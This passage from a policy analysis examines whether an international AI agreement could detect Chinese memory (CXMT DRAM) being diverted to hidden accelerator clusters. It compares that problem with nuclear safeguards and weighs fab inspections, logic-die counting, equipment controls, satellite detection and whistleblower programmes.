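Inspectors inside the fabs could get a much better production figure, because CXMT knows how many working dies it makes. Intelligence agencies may also know more than the public does. But even an exact production figure would have to be compared with an equally exact figure for the memory used in phones, PCs and servers, which nobody has.

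Outsiders' figures for logic dies are not much better. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from about 200,000 to about 800,000 accelerators, too wide a range to reveal 100,000 missing ones. Logic dies are still better to monitor than memory because a cluster uses a larger share of the supply and SMIC has few advanced lines, but inspectors would need access to those lines.

### How much depends on whether China joins

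If China joined an agreement and declared CXMT, inspectors could count CXMT's HBM, but the draft agreement would not require China to report the company's LPDDR or DDR5. Accelerators using that memory would still appear in the records through Huawei and SMIC. Member states would have 120 days to register their AI clusters, including the type, number and location of the chips, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. If China complied, the missing memory count would do little harm, but without it the United States would find it harder to be sure that China was complying.

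If China joined the agreement and diverted memory, CXMT could declare its HBM accurately while sending its LPDDR to a secret site. Inspectors would then have to find the site through its processors, its building or the people involved. Scher and colleagues suggest checking sites with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters. A cluster of 100,000 Ascends would need perhaps 100 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal in one place.

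But a builder could split the cluster. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which might cost more but would be affordable for a state. A site with 5,000 Ascends would draw about 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each site of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". They therefore prefer to track chips, which makes an untracked source of chips very damaging to their approach.

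Inspectors who suspected a site would also need political approval. The draft's governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to approve a surprise inspection, so China could block one on its own territory. If China agreed, inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving the site before then. A refusal would arouse suspicion but would not reveal what was in the building.

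Whistleblowers may be the bigger risk for the builder. A cluster needs engineers, electricians and AI researchers, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues expect even a carefully compartmentalised state project to involve many people. A whistleblower could expose a cluster whatever memory it used, but nobody can say in advance how likely that is.

If China stayed outside the agreement, it would make no declarations for monitors to check and would not need to hide its clusters. Watching the three HBM makers would then serve mainly to enforce an embargo. Members could block HBM shipments to China and estimate how many accelerators China could build with the HBM that got through. CXMT would weaken the embargo by giving Huawei another source of memory. The estimate would also become a minimum, since it would leave out accelerators that used Chinese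 memory.

The agreement would probably not last in that case. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Nuclear safeguards offer the best historical record of inspectors checking declared sites while a state worked at undeclared ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard agreements, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts by weighing, counting and sampling the material.

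Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known attempt in about fifty years to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under nuclear safeguards agreements. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the agreements were in force, and the inspections, which were not designed to find such facilities, did not reveal them. The discovery in the early 1990s that Iraq had come close to making a bomb led governments to negotiate Additional Protocols, which give inspectors more information and access to more places.

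The stronger system has a better record, but a short one. As of 2023, Iran was the only state known to have pursued a nuclear weapons programme while applying a protocol, and inspectors detected some of its undeclared activity. Even under the protocols, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with protocols had undeclared material or activities.

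The record supports the worry about watching only three companies, because states that wanted to cheat did so where inspectors were not looking, and CXMT would be one of those places. It also suggests that a gap in monitoring need not be fatal, since every secret programme that the old inspections missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

Memory differs from nuclear material in important ways, most of which make it harder to monitor. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb and tries to account for every such quantity. DRAM is a consumer product, and CXMT's fabs ship hundreds of millions of chips a month, some of which are always in warehouses, repair shops and discarded phones. Nuclear work also leaves traces. Inspectors found uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran, and the government struggled to explain them. Accelerators would leave no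 comparable trace in a building once they were removed.

The absence of known diversions from declared nuclear sites is therefore weak evidence that CXMT's memory would not be diverted. Nuclear inspectors measured the material closely, but no one would measure commodity DRAM under the draft agreement. Iraq also had to build its secret plants from scratch, while China already has legal fabs with many ordinary customers.

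The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A state that has made enough plutonium for a bomb can keep it for decades, but AI chips typically last only a few years. The owner of a hidden cluster would have to replace its processors repeatedly to keep up, and each replacement would give inspectors at SMIC another chance to notice.

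## What could an agreement do about memory it cannot see?

An agreement could send inspectors into CXMT, or it could leave ordinary memory uncounted and watch logic dies, chipmaking machines or the clusters. Inspectors at CXMT could probably expose a diversion large enough for a million accelerators, but not one for 100,000. Logic dies are easier to account for than memory dies because there are far fewer of them and accelerator dies have no consumer market. Both methods need China's consent.

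### Inspecting CXMT

Most proposals do not include inspections of chip fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposed measures and find such inspections in only three. An inspection of CXMT could borrow these steps from nuclear safeguards:

1. CXMT declares its fabs, its machines and the number of wafers it starts each month for each product. Inspectors check the buildings against their plans to rule out hidden rooms.
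2. Cameras and seals record the wafers that enter and leave each production line.
3. CXMT reports how many dies pass its tests, and inspectors retest a random sample, including rejected dies.
4. CXMT declares its shipments, and large buyers report what they received and how they used it.
5. Inspectors choose shipments at random and trace them to finished products.

The equipment for this is ordinary. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

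Yield loss is the main technical difficulty. At the 80 percent yield assumed earlier, CXMT's 300,000 wafers a month contain 291 million dies, of which 233 million work. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators and its servers would need about 19 million dies. If CXMT diverted them over a year and recorded them as defective, its reported yield would fall from 80 to about 79.5 percent. A fab's yield can easily vary by that much without cheating. Diverting enough dies for a million accelerators would lower the reported yield to 74.5 percent, and CXMT would have to explain the drop.

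Inspectors would do better to count the rejects. If CXMT had to keep its defective dies until inspectors released them, any dies it had diverted and recorded as defective would be missing. It would have recorded 59.8 million rejects a month but have only 58.2 million in storage, a gap of 2.7 percent. However, a state could falsify the rejects too, and CXMT would have to store about 700 million of them a year.

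Tracing shipments works less well because so much memory goes into phones and PCs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that random sampling may not separate small violations from statistical noise. They were writing about checks on how AI chips are used, but the same problem applies here. The hidden cluster would take about 0.7 percent of CXMT's output for the year, so a sample of 500 dies would contain three or four diverted ones. Inspectors would also fail to trace some legitimate dies, because buyers lose, resell or scrap their devices. If that happened with 5 percent of legitimate dies (an invented figure), inspectors would expect 25 failed traces without a diversion and about 28 with one.

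The main harm to CXMT would be the exposure of its trade secrets. Inspectors would learn its yields and customers, and perhaps details of its manufacturing process, which would help Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Earlier treaties limited this kind of exposure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Memory is much easier to get past a gate. The LPDDR5X for 100,000 accelerators would fill about 530,000 packages of 24 GB, each smaller than a postage stamp, and would fit in one van.

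Baker and colleagues describe another way to protect secrets, designed for AI models. Both sides would control access to a small group of computers. The inspecting side would make sure the machines run the agreed tests, and the inspected side would limit what information gets out. CXMT could load its production and test records into such a system, which would report only whether the totals match. Much of the technology Baker and colleagues discuss does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested, but comparing production totals is simpler than testing an AI model.

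### Counting processors instead

An agreement could track logic dies instead of commodity memory. SMIC would declare every wafer of accelerator dies, and inspectors would count the working dies, follow them through packaging and record a serial number for each finished accelerator. They would then check random samples of accelerators from manufacture to destruction.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) notes that foundries, including SMIC, know a lot about the designs they manufacture. He proposes using this knowledge to check whether new chips came from banned research, but inspectors could also use it to recognise an accelerator, whatever memory it will use. As a precedent for keeping inspectors on site, he cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

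Inspectors could track logic dies more easily than memory dies because accelerator dies are large, few and useless in a phone. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would use 5,000 logic wafers, about 0.7 percent of SMIC's advanced output for a year, and its memory, including that in its servers, would be about the same share of CXMT's annual output. But the cluster needs only about 250,000 working logic dies, compared with 19 million memory dies. If Huawei made 1.5 million Ascend 950s in a year at the yields assumed earlier, SMIC would produce about 10.7 million dies for them. Recording 250,000 good dies as defective would lower the reported yield by 2.3 percentage points, four times the effect of hiding the cluster's memory dies the same way at CXMT. Inspectors could also store and count every rejected logic die, because there would be only about 7 million a year.

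Inspectors could then check declared chip counts against memory deliveries. If Huawei declared 750,000 950PRs with 128 GB each, its memory suppliers should have delivered about 96 million GB for them. A much larger delivery would give inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove a violation, since Huawei also uses memory in its phones.

China could object that inspectors at SMIC would see sensitive designs that have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors could use samples of an accelerator die to recognise it without studying the other products on the line, but they would still need to confirm that those products are not accelerators. The count would also have to include Huali's planned 7 nm line, any fabs that Huawei runs and probably some 14 nm lines, since DFSX claims to have built a training chip on that process. It would miss any dies that China stockpiled before the agreement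 began.

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities worldwide that make the most advanced AI chips. China's additional fabs raise that number, but inspectors could cover them if China granted access.

### Controlling the machines

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of AI chipmaking equipment between members, after considering whether the buyer might divert it or leave the agreement. Sales of AI chips would normally go through, because the chips last only a few years, while a fab can produce them for much longer. The drafters worry that a country might join, build a supply chain and then withdraw.

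The draft treaty does not restrict members from selling each other equipment for advanced chips other than AI chips. CXMT's position is unclear because it makes HBM and DDR5 with many of the same machines, and the treaty leaves the definitions to an annex that nobody has written. If the annex covered only machines for stacking HBM, CXMT could expand its ordinary DRAM production without approval.

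A registry would make these controls more useful. Toolmakers would report each sale, and inspectors would visit to confirm that the machine was still in the declared building. Service engineers could report any machine that had moved. The registry could reveal a secret fab or an undeclared expansion, but not memory diverted from an existing fab.

Equipment controls also come too late to stop a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, because CXMT and SMIC already have enough machines to supply one. China's progress with its own tools would weaken the controls further. The case for controls is stronger over the long term, when secret fabs may become practical. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking equipment for that reason.

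### Halting fabs that inspectors cannot track

The draft treaty would halt AI chip production at untracked plants until its technical body approved the tracking arrangements. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt as the last resort that makes production controls work. Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips. They note that a ban would reduce the risk of diversion, but inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making only other products.

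The rule would work fairly well for SMIC. If China refused inspectors there, SMIC would have to stop making accelerators, and declared production of the Ascend would end. SMIC could still make some phone chips, which would make the halt hard to confirm from outside.

For CXMT, the rule would cover HBM but probably not DDR5 or LPDDR5X, since neither is an AI chip. Extending it to all DRAM would be disproportionate. CXMT earns about 9 percent of the world's DRAM revenue, and a halt would deprive phone and PC makers of its chips during a shortage, to prevent a diversion of less than 1 percent of its output. China would have little reason to sign an agreement with that rule. A more plausible version would let CXMT keep making ordinary memory but restrict what it sells to accelerator makers unless inspectors could track those sales.

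### Looking for the clusters

Inspectors could ignore the supply chain and search for the finished cluster. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The table compares the time a cluster would need for such a run with the chance of finding the cluster. Scher and colleagues calculated the times, assuming that the chips share the work well. The power and satellite columns come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column gives the number of CXMT wafers needed to equip the cluster and its servers with memory if it used Huawei's 950PR, counting two 950PRs as one H100.

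| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Satellite detection if nobody hides the site | CXMT wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Reliable | 49,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Mostly reliable | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Poor | 490 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | None | 49 |

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could therefore break the treaty's limit in under two weeks, and satellites would probably miss a cluster that small. Its memory would take less than 0.2 percent of CXMT's monthly output, so inspectors there would miss it too.

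Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of about 10 MW for reliable satellite detection on a single open-source study, and note that intelligence agencies may do better. A 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and its cooling towers give it away because they are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

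Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think searching for secret data centres may work above 50,000 chips, but that an agreement should not rely mainly on it. The two papers are closer than these numbers make them look, because the 10 MW limit is for an unhidden site, while Scher and Thiergart assume a state that spends billions on evading inspectors. Their assumption fits a state that has already diverted memory in secret.

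Electricity records are a weaker clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Smelters, paper mills and chip fabs also draw a lot of power around the clock. The records come from utilities, so foreign inspectors would need China's cooperation to get them. They will also become less useful as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt increases by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continues, chips made five years from now could do the work of a 10 MW site with about 1 MW.

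Workers may notice what satellites miss, and large AI projects involve many of them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. A warehouse manager at CXMT could then notice that a shipment he had packed was missing from the company's declaration.

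Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But a person in China who reported a state project would risk far more than someone who reports a bank. The state could also limit the project to a small group of trusted people, which would be easier if AI systems did more of the research.

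A tip is only useful if inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. The draft treaty is weaker because it would let China block a surprise inspection on its own territory. Scher mentions a possible compromise in which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approves search warrants.

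### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues argue for several layers of verification, each of which could expose a violation if the others failed. Their six layers are:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

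They warn that a cheating state will exploit the weakest part of the system. An agreement has to check what declared clusters do and that no undeclared ones exist. Chinese memory mainly affects the search for undeclared clusters, where chip sensors and data recorders are of little help because nobody has installed them in those clusters.

The first three layers include ways to deal with hidden clusters, such as accelerators that stop working without permission and checks on a chip's movements after manufacture. But these depend on inspectors reaching the chips at the factory. If SMIC made an undeclared batch, all three would fail together. If six independent layers each had a 50 percent chance (an invented figure) of exposing a cluster, they would all miss it 1.6 percent of the time. If the first three failed, the other three would miss it 12.5 percent of the time.

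Inspecting CXMT would provide evidence separate from SMIC's records, although the Chinese government could influence both. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements because a determined state could get around them. They suggest that inspectors could respond to ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained fall in CXMT's yield, by asking for an explanation, then investigating that issue, and then demanding closer monitoring or a temporary pause of AI clusters. This would let inspectors act on weak evidence without accusing China of breaking the agreement.

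### What could persuade China?

China would be unlikely to open CXMT to foreign inspectors unless Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron accepted the same rules for all their DRAM. It would also want inspectors at TSMC and in American data centres. Such a deal could favour China, since owners outside the country hold most of the world's AI chips and Beijing has as much reason as Washington to fear a secret project by the other.

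South Korea would have to agree too, and its companies would have good reason to object to inspections. CXMT trails them technically, so it has more to learn from their fabs than they do from its fabs, and the alleged leaks from Samsung would make them more cautious. Using inspectors from countries without a memory industry would reduce the risk of leaks. Company staff could also accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear inspections.

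Washington could also offer to remove CXMT from the Section 1260H list, promise not to put it on the Entity List, approve more chipmaking equipment, or allow sales of HBM, which Chinese negotiators have already requested. HBM might be the best offer, because Huawei would have less reason to use LPDDR and inspectors could count the foreign stacks. But HBM would also let China build better accelerators, so the United States would probably agree only if those accelerators went into monitored data centres.

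The draft treaty also gives countries reasons to join. Members would normally not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members, while members could keep producing AI chips under monitoring. China would also get a say over sales of AI chipmaking equipment to American, Taiwanese and South Korean fabs if those governments joined. That influence may be worth more to Beijing than access to any particular machine.

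After the Pentagon's one-day removal of CXMT from its list, China may still doubt that Washington would keep its promises. A gradual start might help. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical early stage in which the two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres. The countries could add memory production to these reports and test the accounting before any inspector entered a fab.

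### If China refuses

If China kept inspectors out of CXMT but admitted them to SMIC, they could still count logic dies but could not cross-check that count against memory. This may be the most realistic compromise, because logic dies are the better thing to count. Inspectors would still have to worry about old stockpiles and undeclared fabs.

If China refused access to both companies, members could halt cooperation on equipment and rely on toolmakers' records, satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That inference works only if China has already promised access. If it rejected inspections during the negotiations, it would break no rule, and the other governments would have to decide whether to sign an agreement without inspections.

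The parties to an agreement would be taking a large risk. At the yields assumed earlier, SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month could supply dies for up to 1.2 million Ascend 950s. Subtracting the phone chips and accelerators that Chinese companies sell openly would lower that limit, but public estimates of those products are too rough to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators.
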